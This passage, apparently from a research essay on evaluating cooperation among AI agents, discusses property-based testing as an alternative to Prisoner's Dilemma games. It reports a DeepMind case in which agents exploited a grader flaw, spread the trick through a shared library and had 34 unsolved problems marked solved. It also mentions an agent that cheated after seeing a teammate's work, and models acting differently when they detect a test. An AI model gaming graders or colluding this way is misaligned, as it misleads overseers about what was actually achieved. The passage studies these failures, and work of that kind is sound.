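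Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a similar case in which nobody planted a cheat. In a DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, a trick for exploiting the flaw had spread through a shared library, and the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. According to DeepMind, some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the spread was due to that pressure and how much to the shared library.

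### Measuring properties instead of outcomes

Some researchers doubt that simulated dilemmas are a good test of language models. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that cooperation in such games doesn't justify confidence about real-world behaviour. Classic dilemmas are simple and very likely appear in the models' training data, and models respond to changes in wording even when the payoffs stay the same. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

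Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised prompts support the point about wording. Tilli also worries that an agent might cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its goals, which would give false reassurance about a more capable successor. This is hard to rule out in the games between copies, where most models cooperated to some extent in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma despite instructions to maximise their own reward. They may have reasoned that a copy would do the same as they did, learned from human text that cooperating is the nice answer, or failed to notice that defecting pays more. Each explanation predicts different behaviour with a stranger, but the experiment did not include a different partner, which could have helped to separate them.

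Tilli proposes to study agents' properties instead. This takes two kinds of work. One finds out how a property affects what happens when agents interact, and the other measures how strongly a given agent has that property. The proposed list has five groups:

- basic motives, such as altruism, spite and patience
- understanding of itself and others, including the ability to judge who can be trusted
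- communication and commitment, including keeping promises, making threats and deceiving
- response to social norms, including willingness to punish those who break them
- strategic ability, including how easy the agent is to exploit

A tester can measure one property with many different tasks, so the result depends less on the wording of any single task. Some of these tasks may also be harder to recognise as tests than the Prisoner's Dilemma. If researchers knew which properties lead to conflict, a developer could check for them before the agent interacted with any co-players.

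The Concordia organisers tried something similar when they inferred each entry's abilities from its scores and the skill labels. The best entries differed from the baseline most in persuasion, while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But the inferred abilities came from the same few environments as the scores, and for some entries they predicted new scores less accurately than the entry's average score did. Using separate tasks to test each property would avoid the first problem, but researchers would still have to show that the results predict behaviour in groups.

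An agent can also show a property in one group and not in another, as Tilli acknowledges. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed to follow the rules when it worked alone, but seemed to cheat after looking once at a teammate's accepted work. A measure of its tendency to follow norms would therefore have to specify the co-players, just as a robustness score does. Partly for this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation would keep simulations to check whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted.
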